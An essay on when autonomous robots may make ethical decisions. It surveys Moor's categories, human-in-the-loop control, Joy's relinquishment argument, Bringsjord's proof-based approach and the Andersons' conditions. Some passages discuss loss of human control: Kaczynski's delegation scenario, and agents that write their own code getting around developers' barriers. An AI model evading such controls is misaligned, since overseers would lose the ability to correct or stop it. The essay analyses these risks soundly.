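# When Robots May Make Ethical Decisions That Affect Human Lives

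## What it means for a robot to make an ethical decision

Robots have begun to act without a person directing each step, including in hospitals, in homes, on public roads and on battlefields, where a bad choice can injure, kill or wrong someone. Some philosophers, engineers and lawyers want to restrict such machines or not build them at all, while others want development to continue. In *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection they edited, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson hold that autonomous robots become acceptable if they act on sound ethical principles in areas where people who study ethics agree.

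Machine ethics, the Andersons' field, tries to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that the machines can resolve dilemmas without asking anyone. Older work on the ethics of technology treats a machine as a tool and holds its user wholly responsible for good conduct. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), who argue against the project in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, trace the name "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop.

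Three examples recur in the debate. When a patient refuses her medicine, an eldercare robot can accept the refusal, ask again later or tell her doctor, and each choice may harm her health or reduce her control over her own life. When a child runs into the road, a self-driving car's software must decide almost at once how to distribute the danger among the child, the passengers and anyone in the next lane. An autonomous weapon, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human intervention, and the people within its range may be soldiers or civilians. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns of the use of such weapons by police as well as armies.

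### Robots, autonomy and decisions

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts physically on the world. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for terms in the field, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. ("Actuated" means driven by motors or something similar.) Neither definition requires a human shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* counts cars and planes that steer themselves as robots, and humanoid machines as only a minuscule share of the total. Software without a body falls outside the definition, although several writers on machine ethics call it a robot too, and some of their most useful examples are programs.

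Anderson and Anderson explain autonomy with two vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one around the room, whereas a Roomba, a small cleaning robot, moves around on its own. By their definition, a machine is autonomous if, after its design, it functions without human causal intervention for a substantial portion of its behaviour.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, call a car autonomous if it can drive many routes and respond to what it meets on them. A robot that can only follow one pre-programmed route does not qualify, even if nobody is controlling it.

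Autonomy of this sort comes in degrees and requires much less than what philosophers usually mean by the word, which is the basis of personhood and responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a robot can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising the question of whether to hold it responsible, and certainly without having free will or consciousness. In the medical use of the word, respecting a patient's autonomy means respecting her right to run her own life. The robot's autonomy can conflict with the patient's in the medicine case, because the more the robot does on its own initiative, the less she may have left to decide.

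"Decision" also has a limited sense here. A robot decides when its program selects one action from several it could have performed, whether or not the machine is aware of choosing. The decision is ethically consequential if those actions differ in how they harm, benefit, respect or wrong a person.

The words "respect" and "wrong" belong in that definition because a robot can behave badly without injuring anyone. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a simple mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and then lectures her about the medicine's importance. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. Later, when she has company and sends the robot away, it says "You don't love me anymore" and leaves, which delights her guests.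 The Andersons argue that, assuming she is a competent adult, the lecture shows her little respect, the watching seems to violate her privacy, and the parting line leads her to expect affection that the robot is incapable of.

A definition this wide covers many machines, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins think is a problem. They criticize the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who argues that robots need moral competence because almost any everyday situation can turn into one where whatever the robot does may harm somebody. They reply that if harm includes the misuse of personal data, then phones, fridges and kettles need moral competence too, which is absurd. This objection counts against Scheutz's inference but not against the definition, because a machine's choice can have ethical consequences without the machine having to reason about ethics.

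### Four ways for a machine to be ethical

The usual way to classify machines ethically comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with the **ethical impact agent**, any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is a small robot jockey that rides racing camels in Qatar, which reduces the exploitation of children as riders even though the robot has no ethics programmed into it. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time.

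An **implicit ethical agent** has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine checks that the funds are available, pays out the right sum and often limits daily withdrawals. Its transactions are honest even though it has no internal representation of honesty. Anderson and Anderson observe that this works because designers can anticipate what a cash machine might do. Designers cannot do the same for an eldercare robot, which has to weigh several ethically significant factors in unforeseen situations.

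This explains the interest in the **explicit ethical agent**, a machine that represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose what to do. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves, and assesses them by how far they advance checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent the situation, identify the actions open to it, and assess them by some ethical theory. It would act, in Moor's phrase, "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Formosa and Ryan give the crude example of a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer, because this maximises total happiness, which its program treats as right. They believe engineers could probably build a very simplistic version today, but treat whether anyone should as a separate question.

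Finally, a **full ethical agent** makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor doubts that robots will reach this level in the foreseeable future, if ever, and thinks work on explicit agents can go ahead without settling the question.

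Giving patients medicine illustrates the differences between the four kinds of ethical agent. A dispenser that releases pills at noon is an ethical impact agent, since the patient's health depends on it. If it has a lock that prevents a second dose, it is an implicit ethical agent as well. A robot that represents both the harm of a missed dose and the patient's right to refuse, and computes from these whether to call the doctor, is an explicit ethical agent. A human nurse doing the same job is a full ethical agent.

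The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not always clear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that one machine can belong to several kinds at once. For example, an engineer could give a car the bare rule "steer towards the lane with fewer obstacles of human size", with no mention of happiness or of right and wrong. In the kind of crash described earlier, this car would do exactly what the pedestrian-counting car does, so an observer could not tell them apart. They would differ only if somebody asked for a justification, or in a new kind of situation, where a general principle might still give an answer and the bare rule would not.

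Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, are even harder to classify. Formosa and Ryan count a network trained on ethical data as potentially explicit because it can adjust to novel cases. Anderson and Anderson report the view that such networks fall in a grey area. Susan Leigh Anderson wants a machine to be able to state, in understandable language, the principle it used, but a trained network has no such principle readily available.

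Wandmacher (2016) objects in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* that nothing less than a full ethical agent is an agent at all. This is persuasive for the simplest machines, and Formosa and Ryan themselves say that "agent" makes little sense for a kettle that can burn your hand. But Moor's distinctions still hold if we call these machines devices, because they concern how a machine is built, including whether its designers put ethics in as fixed safeguards or as principles it computes with.

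The related term **artificial moral agent** causes more confusion because some writers define it more broadly than others. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, cites a survey that applies it to anything capable of moral behaviour "or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". That definition would include cash machines that dispense the correct amount, which nobody objects to. The dispute only makes sense under the narrower definition from van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in which the robot does its own moral reasoning, beyond safety and security, without real-time input from a human user.

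### Working in a moral situation and holding a moral role

A machine can work in life-and-death situations without making the decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role, and their best example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls. It correlates the caller's breathing and speech patterns with the risk of a heart attack and shows the result to the operator, who decides what to do and bears the responsibility. A dog in a care home is similar. Its trainers make it safe and reliable around frail people, and nobody demands that it reason about ethics.

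A machine's role depends more on how people arrange the work around it than on the machine itself. Suppose an emergency service connected Corti's output directly to ambulance dispatch, so that a high score sent an ambulance and a low score did not. The same program, with no change to its code, would now decide who gets help. This is *delegation*, which means handing a decision to a machine so that no person makes it at the time of action. Some cases fall in between, such as an operator who still formally makes the decision but has stopped questioning the screen and sends an ambulance whenever it flags a risk.

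Competence also does not settle who should have the role. Moor remarks that even if a robot were perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, she would be justified in wanting to choose it herself. He allows that competence can also be a reason to give a robot the role. The human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, which destroyed much of New Orleans, was dangerously incompetent, and he thinks a robotic decision-maker might one day distribute aid more fairly.

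Engineers and military lawyers describe how people and machines divide the work by the person's place in a loop. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each action before the machine takes it, as when a weapon's operator must confirm every target. With a human *on the loop*, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as in a self-driving car with a safety driver ready to grab the wheel. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts with no person involved, as when the same car drives with empty front seats and nobody monitoring it.

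People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, which can hide how much control a person has. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on the American military's use of AI, finds that "in the loop" generally conveys some direct human involvement, without fixing how much. DiNapoli also cites a 2012 report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, which defines human-in-the-loop weapons much more strictly, as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop arrangements vary just as widely. One supervisor may have ten minutes to study a proposed strike and another only two seconds. Both can stop it, but the second has in practice delegated the decision. Such worries have led to the demand for *meaningful* human control, which means roughly that the system must respond to human reasons and that its behaviour must be traceable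 to a person who understands it.

### Three senses of "acceptable"

Calling a robot acceptable may mean that using it is morally permissible, that the public accepts it, or that the law allows it. Each claim needs different evidence: ethical argument for the first, surveys or buying habits for the second, and the statutes of a particular country for the third.

Moor's example of camel jockeys shows that what is legal, what is ethical and what people accept can differ widely. Owners of racing camels in the Gulf once used small children as jockeys because camels run faster with lighter riders. Traffickers bought or kidnapped many of these children from countries such as Sudan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The University of Oxford's *Robot camel jockeys. Yes, really* (2017), a case study by Paula Boddington, collects reports of starvation, sexual abuse and deaths. Various countries had had child-labour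 laws for years, but owners reportedly flouted them routinely. The practice was illegal and plainly wrong, yet the people who ran the sport accepted it.

Gulf states began banning child camel jockeys in 2005, starting with the United Arab Emirates, and robots replaced the children. The robots are lawful and popular. Owners found them cool, and *Vogue* ran a photo shoot. It is harder to say whether introducing them was morally acceptable. Researchers found that hospitals were admitting fewer children with injuries consistent with falling from a camel, but the ban may also have kept injured children away from hospital. The Ansar Burney Trust, a human rights organisation, found that some 3,000 former child jockeys were missing. Other reports claim that the vast majority of those in the Emirates returned to their families. Robots have also reportedly given the camels electric shocks.

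Much of this comes from press and campaign reports that contradict one another, so the University of Oxford case study urges caution about declaring the robots a success. Using robot jockeys is surely better than using trafficked children, but Anti-Slavery International had already pointed out in 2006 that hiring adult jockeys on fair terms was a simpler alternative.

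## Whether to keep developing autonomous robots or restrict them

Whether to develop or restrict an autonomous robot often depends on what people would do without it, as the camel jockeys show. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for giving up whole technologies.

### Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans extinct. His argument runs roughly as follows:

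1. All three technologies will lead to things that can copy themselves.
2. Such things could get out of control and do damage up to and including human extinction. A bomb explodes only once, but one self-copying robot can become many.
3. Using these technologies will take knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident.
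4. No defence will be ready in time, and building one would be at least as dangerous as the threat.
5. If the unlimited pursuit of knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, people should limit it.

Joy concludes that the only realistic option is "relinquishment", which means not developing technologies that are too dangerous and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

This argument fits engineered germs much better than robots. A germ needs only a host to multiply, whereas a robot would have to obtain and assemble chips, motors and metal, so knowledge alone would probably not be enough. Joy explains why a defensive shield made of nanomachines might attack the living world it was meant to protect, but for robots he mostly asserts that "similar difficulties" apply. The odds he quotes, such as the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human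 extinction, are not specific to robots.

He also thought that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species would then be only a small step away. Progress in AI software has made the prediction about intelligence harder to dismiss than it was in 2000, but robots' physical abilities are still limited. In October 2026 Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that no robot system could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process. A robot species would have to build more robots, which is presumably harder than doing laundry.

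Joy also worries that people will come to depend on machines to make their decisions. He quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes he condemns but whose reasoning on this point he felt he had to confront. Kaczynski predicted that people would hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for any human, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Nobody seizes power in this scenario, and each step looks sensible when people take it. Because the danger comes from delegation, it also applies to care robots and traffic systems that will never copy themselves.

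### Bringsjord's reply: robots that must prove their actions permissible

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thinks that Joy's argument about robots fails and that people should worry more about what some humans may do with robots. Bringsjord (2006) asks in his lecture slides, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, how to ensure that robots in hospitals and on battlefields always behave ethically. He sums up Joy's answer as "We can't". His own answer is that robots should perform only actions that software can prove permissible.

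*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes requiring a proof that each meaningful action a robot takes is at least permissible under an ethical code. People would choose the code and translate it into a *deontic logic*, a formal language with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. They would also add facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the software could not determine whether an action was permissible, the robot would stop and wait for people to decide. Bringsjord and colleagues trust proof more than testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next situation.

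Their example has two robots, each caring for one patient in intensive care. Robot 1 could switch off its patient's life support to provide organs for five people who will otherwise die. Robot 2 could delay its patient's expensive pain medicine to save the hospital money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | Robot 1 and the life support | Robot 2 and the pain medicine | Can the software prove the best outcome? |
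|---|---|---|---|
| J | must switch it off | no rule | no |
| J* | must switch it off | must delay it | no |
| O | no rule | must not delay it | no |
| O* | must not switch it off | must not delay it | yes |

The best outcome is that one patient stays on life support and the other gets her medicine. If the robots do whatever they are strictly obliged to do, this outcome follows directly from O*. It does not follow from O, which contains nothing harmful but gives Robot 1 no instruction about life support.

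However, such a proof guarantees only that the robots follow their ethical code. If the hospital chose J*, the same software could prove just as rigorously that Robot 1 ought to let its patient die. Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of code to human overseers and express no preference among ethical theories. The proof also depends on its input facts. If a sensor confuses two patients, the robot can give the drug to the wrong one even though the proof is valid.

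Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties with their approach. Searching for proofs takes time, although they think computers could handle the four million or so formulas that a realistic case might need. A deeper problem arises when people break the rules, as a paradox by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. Suppose that Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation, and that it ought to be the case that if he operates, he tells the patient beforehand. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell her that he will. Now suppose he does not operate. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that he ought to tell her, and the other two imply that he ought not to. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction like this, so a robot using this system could "prove" that any action was permissible. Other deontic logics avoid the problem, and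 in 2006 the team was still trying to adapt them.

Finally, the method is useless where nobody can write down an ethical code, so they strongly recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear language. Their reply to Joy is optimistic, but it still includes this restriction. The method also does little about the malicious individuals in Joy's argument, since somebody who wants a robot to kill people will not install the proof checker.

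### Kinds of restriction

People who want to restrict robots may have very different policies in mind. Joy wants relinquishment, modeled on the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons before the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons.

A **moratorium** stops the work only for a time, or until developers meet some condition. The historian Michael Bess argues for such a delay in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. He is unimpressed by the usual safeguards, such as off switches, built-in morality, or Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, under which robots may not harm people and must obey them. He thinks these all beg the question of whether the being is genuinely autonomous. That may be a good reason to postpone human-level artificial minds, but it hardly applies to a robot that reminds people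 to take their pills, which is autonomous only in that it works unattended.

A **ban on one use** of a technology does not restrict its other uses. Campaigners want a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and governments are still discussing one. The European Union passed a narrower ban in 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

Authorities or makers can also **limit where a robot operates**, for instance by testing driverless cars in controlled environments before allowing them on busy streets. They can instead limit the subjects it makes decisions about, as in Anderson and Anderson's condition about agreement in ethics or Bringsjord and colleagues' advice about life-or-death situations.

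Under a system of **approval before sale**, the maker has to show that a product meets certain requirements before anyone can buy it. Unlike a ban, this rewards companies for making their robots safer.

Some would limit machines to an advisory role. Conscious Entities' 2019 blog post *Do We Need Ethical AI?* reports that Amanda Sharkey, who writes on robot ethics, would rather keep robots away from ethical decisions than make them good enough to be trusted with them, partly because, in her view, robots cannot understand the complex background to human situations. Corti, which alerts emergency operators to a possible cardiac arrest, shows that an advisory machine can still be useful when lives are at stake. But advice does not help when there is no time to read it, such as when a child runs into the road.

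### A limit on autonomy itself

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose restricting the degree of autonomy instead of a particular use. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and write mainly about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the AI model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At successive levels, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools and what to do with them, then decides when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and only this level counts as "fully autonomous".

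Mitchell and colleagues object to the highest level mainly because developers could lose control. As long as developers decide what code an agent can use, they can block dangerous actions in advance, for example by preventing it from communicating with outsiders. A program that writes its own code may get around such barriers in ways nobody foresaw. Actions that are each safe may also combine into something harmful, which the researchers consider especially serious where the safeguards protect lives, as with autonomous surgeons or missile systems.

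By this standard, few of the robots discussed so far are fully autonomous. A driverless car that only runs the software its maker installed does not qualify. The proposal would cover a robot that wrote and ran its own control programs, but it restricts robots much less than its title suggests.

Mitchell and colleagues support the claim that risk grows with autonomy with a review of research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, rather than accident counts. They find that some benefits also grow, including how much the system can help. Their most striking case is from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for keeping a human in the loop when a mistake could start a nuclear war and people have at least minutes to check,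 but much weaker evidence for doing so when a machine has to brake within a second.

### Whether the benefits justify the risks

Robots can take over work that injures or kills people. Mitchell and colleagues themselves mention defusing bombs and removing poisons. This is a strong argument for robots but a weaker one for *autonomous* robots, because a person can steer a bomb-disposal machine from a safe distance. Autonomy helps only where remote control is inadequate, such as when walls block the signal or events happen too fast for the operator to react.

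Supporters of care robots also point to shortages of carers. If nobody is available to check on a patient at night, the robot should be compared with no check at all rather than with an attentive nurse. Anderson and Anderson, writing in Scientific American, warn that preventing robots from doing anything ethically sensitive could rule out tasks that would greatly improve people's lives. This seems a sound objection to a blanket ban, since even reminding someone to take her medicine is ethically sensitive. But shortages of carers result partly from what societies choose to pay them, and better wages might help patients more than robots would. Robots that cannot do laundry would also save people little housework.

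Critics stress irreversible harm, especially death. Human nurses and drivers cause deaths too, so irreversibility alone does not count against machines in particular. A more important difference is that robots of one model share their software. A fault in ten thousand identical robots could repeat the same mistake in ten thousand homes before anyone noticed, while a careless nurse endangers only her own patients. The manufacturer could at least recall those robots or correct the program, but nobody could recall Joy's self-copying machines, so his conclusion would be reasonable if his premises were true of robots.

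If a machine would prevent deaths, each year of delay also kills people, and researchers have tried to estimate how many deaths delaying self-driving cars would cause. This argument assumes that the machine is better than what it replaces, which is hard to know before anyone has used it. That is a reason to run limited trials, which provide the missing evidence while exposing few people to the risk. Joy thinks rice engineered to contain vitamin A is probably a good thing if its developers take proper care, but he denies that more knowledge or near-immortality would be worth a serious risk of extinction.

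Another objection is that restrictions achieve nothing if others keep building robots. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), an early reply to Joy, calls his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Joy himself gives some of the reasons. Radioactivity made nuclear tests fairly easy to monitor, but robotics is largely commercial, and the same research can be used for harmless and harmful machines. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He still believes that verification is possible and cites the biological weapons treaty as a precedent, but the Soviet Union joined that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

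The objection that somebody else will build the technology anyway is a serious problem for relinquishment but hardly a problem for approval before sale. A ban on self-copying machines could fail if a single group ignored it. But a country that decides which care robots its hospitals may buy protects its own patients whatever happens elsewhere, though it loses some business and perhaps some benefits. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, since an army that gives them up may face an enemy that has not.

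### Robots and rules in late 2026

Most autonomous robots in homes do one job, such as vacuuming or mowing the lawn. Hospitals use robots for surgery, but in the familiar systems a surgeon controls the instruments from a console. The most visible autonomous robots on the streets are driverless cars. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, planned tests in ten more cities.

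Many robots that look autonomous get remote help from people. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Waymo describes a smaller role for remote staff, in which the car drives itself and requests their advice in confusing situations. A video of a robot at work does not show which kind of help it is getting, so how many are in use is a poor guide to how many decisions people have delegated to robots.

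The European Union regulates many robots through product-safety law, though cars and weapons come under other laws. Its new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, which still governs machines that go on the market before then. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the EU wants the regulation to deal with new risks from AI and autonomous mobile machinery. Manufacturers must meet health and safety requirements and provide instructions that users can easily understand. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, says certain categories of machinery must also go through specific assessment procedures.

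The EU's AI Act would have imposed a second set of duties on machinery containing high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. It postpones the Act's high-risk duties in general to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery, so in principle manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the Act. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the certification company Intertek expects the EU to introduce equivalent requirements later through detailed rules under the Machinery Regulation. Before the Omnibus became law, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to assess risks by the current state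 of science and technology rather than wait for new official standards.

All of this concerns health and safety, so a care robot could meet every requirement for its motors, sensors and software and still lecture its patient or pretend to love her.

The calls in 2026 to slow down AI are mostly about the most capable AI models, not robots. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed with him (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety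 Concerns*, September 2026). NDTV reported the same month that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans. None of Amodei's three steps would stop a company from selling a care robot. A slowdown could still affect robots indirectly, because developers have begun to build large language models into them, as Mitchell and colleagues point out.

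## The argument that ethical decision-making makes autonomous robots acceptable

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson want care robots to have ethical principles as well as safe motors and sensors, and they think that a robot with the right principles may do some kinds of work alone. Their case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is work that people would like to hand over to machines entirely, because it is dangerous or unpleasant, because too few people are available to do it, or because machines would do it better.
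2. People cannot supervise everything such a machine does without losing the benefit of handing the work over.
3. A machine that affects people should not act alone without ethical guidance.
4. In some limited areas ethicists agree about what is right, and a machine can work it out from principles.
5. So a machine may act alone in those areas if it follows the principles, and it should not act alone elsewhere.

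Anderson and Anderson make most of these points in the introduction to *Machine Ethics*. Susan Leigh Anderson presents them to a general audience in *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics* (2016).

The premises do not establish the conclusion, because Premise 3 makes ethical guidance necessary, while the conclusion requires it to be sufficient. Someone could accept all four premises and still oppose a robot that acts alone, perhaps because nobody could fairly be blamed for its mistakes, or because a frightened patient deserves human company. The argument therefore works best against people whose only objection to robots is that they have no ethics.

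### Doubts about the premises

The first premise depends heavily on the word "entirely". Some contributors to *Machine Ethics* are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all, but they can still want machines to help. Formosa and Ryan, who support building ethical robots, see a particular reason for caution in care work. Looking after vulnerable people exercises moral skills that carers may lose if they hand the work over, a concern that doesn't apply to chores such as vacuuming.

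As for the second premise, a robot could handle routine reminders by itself and ring a nurse when something difficult comes up. A robot that stopped for every moral judgement would be of little use if it stopped often, but a patient who refuses her pills once a week would mean only a few calls to the nurse. A more serious problem is that the robot has to recognise which situations to refer. The designers of the robot that lectured its patient about her pillbox presumably did not think of a reminder as an ethical problem. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson proposes applying the ethical principle to every action, however trivial, so that the robot never has to sort ethical situations from the rest.

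The Andersons support the third premise mainly by claiming that nobody would feel comfortable with machines that act alone without ethical safeguards. This is a claim about what the public accepts, and people can feel comfortable with a machine that treats someone badly, as the guests in the reminder robot's video did. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, which the Andersons quote on smart homes, offers a better argument. Designers can build assumptions about users into a program without any ethical research, so a robot with no deliberate ethical guidance still treats people according to somebody's idea of how to treat them. This is a good reason for someone to think about the ethics beforehand, but it does not yet show that the robot should do any of that thinking.

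The philosopher Ryan Tonkens disputes the fourth premise, arguing that people will never all agree on which ethical theory to program into a machine. Susan Anderson's approach does not require this agreement, because a robot that works in one limited area needs answers only for that area, and ethicists who disagree about theories often agree about cases. They may not agree about enough cases, however.

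### When the Andersons would let a robot act alone

The Andersons set four conditions:

- The robot works in a limited domain. A search-and-rescue robot has to decide where to look first, given how many victims may be in each place and how likely they are to survive. A robot that looks after one old person never faces that choice, but it does have to respect her wishes.
- Ethicists agree about acceptable behaviour in that domain.
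- The robot chooses its actions by explicit principles, which can also guide it in situations that its designers did not foresee.
- The robot can justify each action by stating, in language people understand, the principle behind it.

Susan Anderson gives a partly strategic reason for requiring agreement among ethicists. She expects a backlash against all autonomous machines if machines act alone on matters that ethicists dispute. That gives people who want more robots a reason to be careful, but it does not show that it is wrong for machines to act alone in such cases. Formosa and Ryan point out that people make decisions on disputed ethical matters all the time, and that a car about to crash has to do something even if ethicists disagree about what it should do.

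The Andersons used to hold that no machine should act alone where it would have to make life-and-death decisions, because these are controversial. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars. She reasons that everyone agrees on causing the least harm, and she is confident that driverless cars would cause less harm than human drivers. She would let the public have a say in what the cars do when somebody is bound to die. This considerably loosens the requirement of agreement. People may agree that fewer deaths are better and still disagree about whom a car should hit. If agreement on a general aim is enough, it is hard to think of a useful machine that would be ruled out.

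The conditions about principles and justification are stricter. Michael Anderson doubts that anyone can guarantee ethical behaviour from deep learning, in which a network learns from large amounts of data, because the data is unvetted and the result is opaque. Large language models, which are built this way, can produce a fluent justification for almost any action, but the justification is weak evidence that the stated principle produced the action. By the Andersons' conditions, a robot run by such a model should not act alone, unless perhaps a separate program with explicit principles makes the final decision.

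### Starting with machines that advise

Susan Anderson would begin with a program that gives people ethical advice and only later build machines that act on their own. She has practical reasons for this order, but Anderson and Anderson explain that her main reason concerns the moral standing of the machine itself. Suppose a robot's battery is nearly empty and its patient wants a cup of tea. The robot's needs count in their own right only if it has moral standing; otherwise they count only as far as they affect the patient. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the robot has moral standing, which Anderson expects to be especially difficult in the case of intelligent machines. A program that advises a nurse avoids this problem because it compares only the nurse's possible actions toward other people.

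Anderson has since weakened this reason. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, she denies that a machine must determine its own status to decide how to treat others. Michael Anderson adds that a robot should maintain itself simply so that it can keep serving its user. This seems right for the robots they have in mind, but it removes most of the original case for starting with advice.

A more ordinary reason to have the program advise a nurse rather than act is that she can ignore bad advice. The hospital could also compare her decisions with the program's and learn how often they differ before letting the program act. But somebody has to be there to take the advice. The Andersons' favourite example is an old person who wants to stay at home when no trained carer is available, and a program that advises carers would not help that person.

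### Whether ethical robots are inevitable

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building ethical robots, find all of them inadequate, and conclude that the burden of proof lies with the builders. They do not claim that such robots are impossible. Formosa and Ryan replied point by point, as did Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Its eight authors include the Andersons and often disagree with one another.

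Some machine ethicists think that robots with moral reasoning are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people choose whether to give a robot in such a place a moral role. Corti, which only advises emergency operators, shows that they can choose not to. A robot without a moral role needs no ethics, just as a hospital coffee machine needs none.

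This is a good reply to the claim that ethical robots are inevitable, and Alan Winfield, a roboticist and one of Poulsen's colleagues, agrees with the reply. The Andersons respond that they never made that claim. They predicted only that people would build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and that these machines would *need* ethics. They would also keep humans in the loop where the ethics is disputed.

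Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, finds a weakness in the dilemma itself. If a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands over the moral role as well. Corti has no such role only because its makers automated part of the operator's job and left the rest to her. Fossa admits that society could forbid full automation of such tasks, but he thinks it naïve to expect purely moral considerations to decide the matter. People therefore have a choice, but they make it when they decide how much of a job to automate, and they may not notice that it is a moral one.

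### Whether a safety feature can settle a refusal of medicine

The critics also reject the claim that robots need ethics to avoid hurting people. Lawnmowers can hurt people too, and engineers dealt with that by putting a guard over the blades. Lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. If the aim is to prevent harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe robots. They think calling a robot "moral" makes it easy for users to believe that it cares about them.

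The Andersons reply that ethics is about doing the best thing available, which sometimes includes causing harm. A robot looking after a small boy might rightly push him over to stop him from running in front of a car. Formosa and Ryan list three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough. A robot may let harm happen by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river and a perfectly safe robot stays on the bank. It may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, for instance when medicine is scarce. Or safety may conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

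Suppose an old woman refuses her evening pill. A robot designed only for safety might keep pressing her, because taking the pill is the safest option. A sensor that can detect a hand in a lift door cannot measure how much her choice should count against her health. Fossa gives an even clearer example, in which a robot feeds a patient who is very weak but thinks clearly, and does so without hurting her. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot goes on feeding her. The robot has no safety fault, yet it is arguably doing her a serious wrong.

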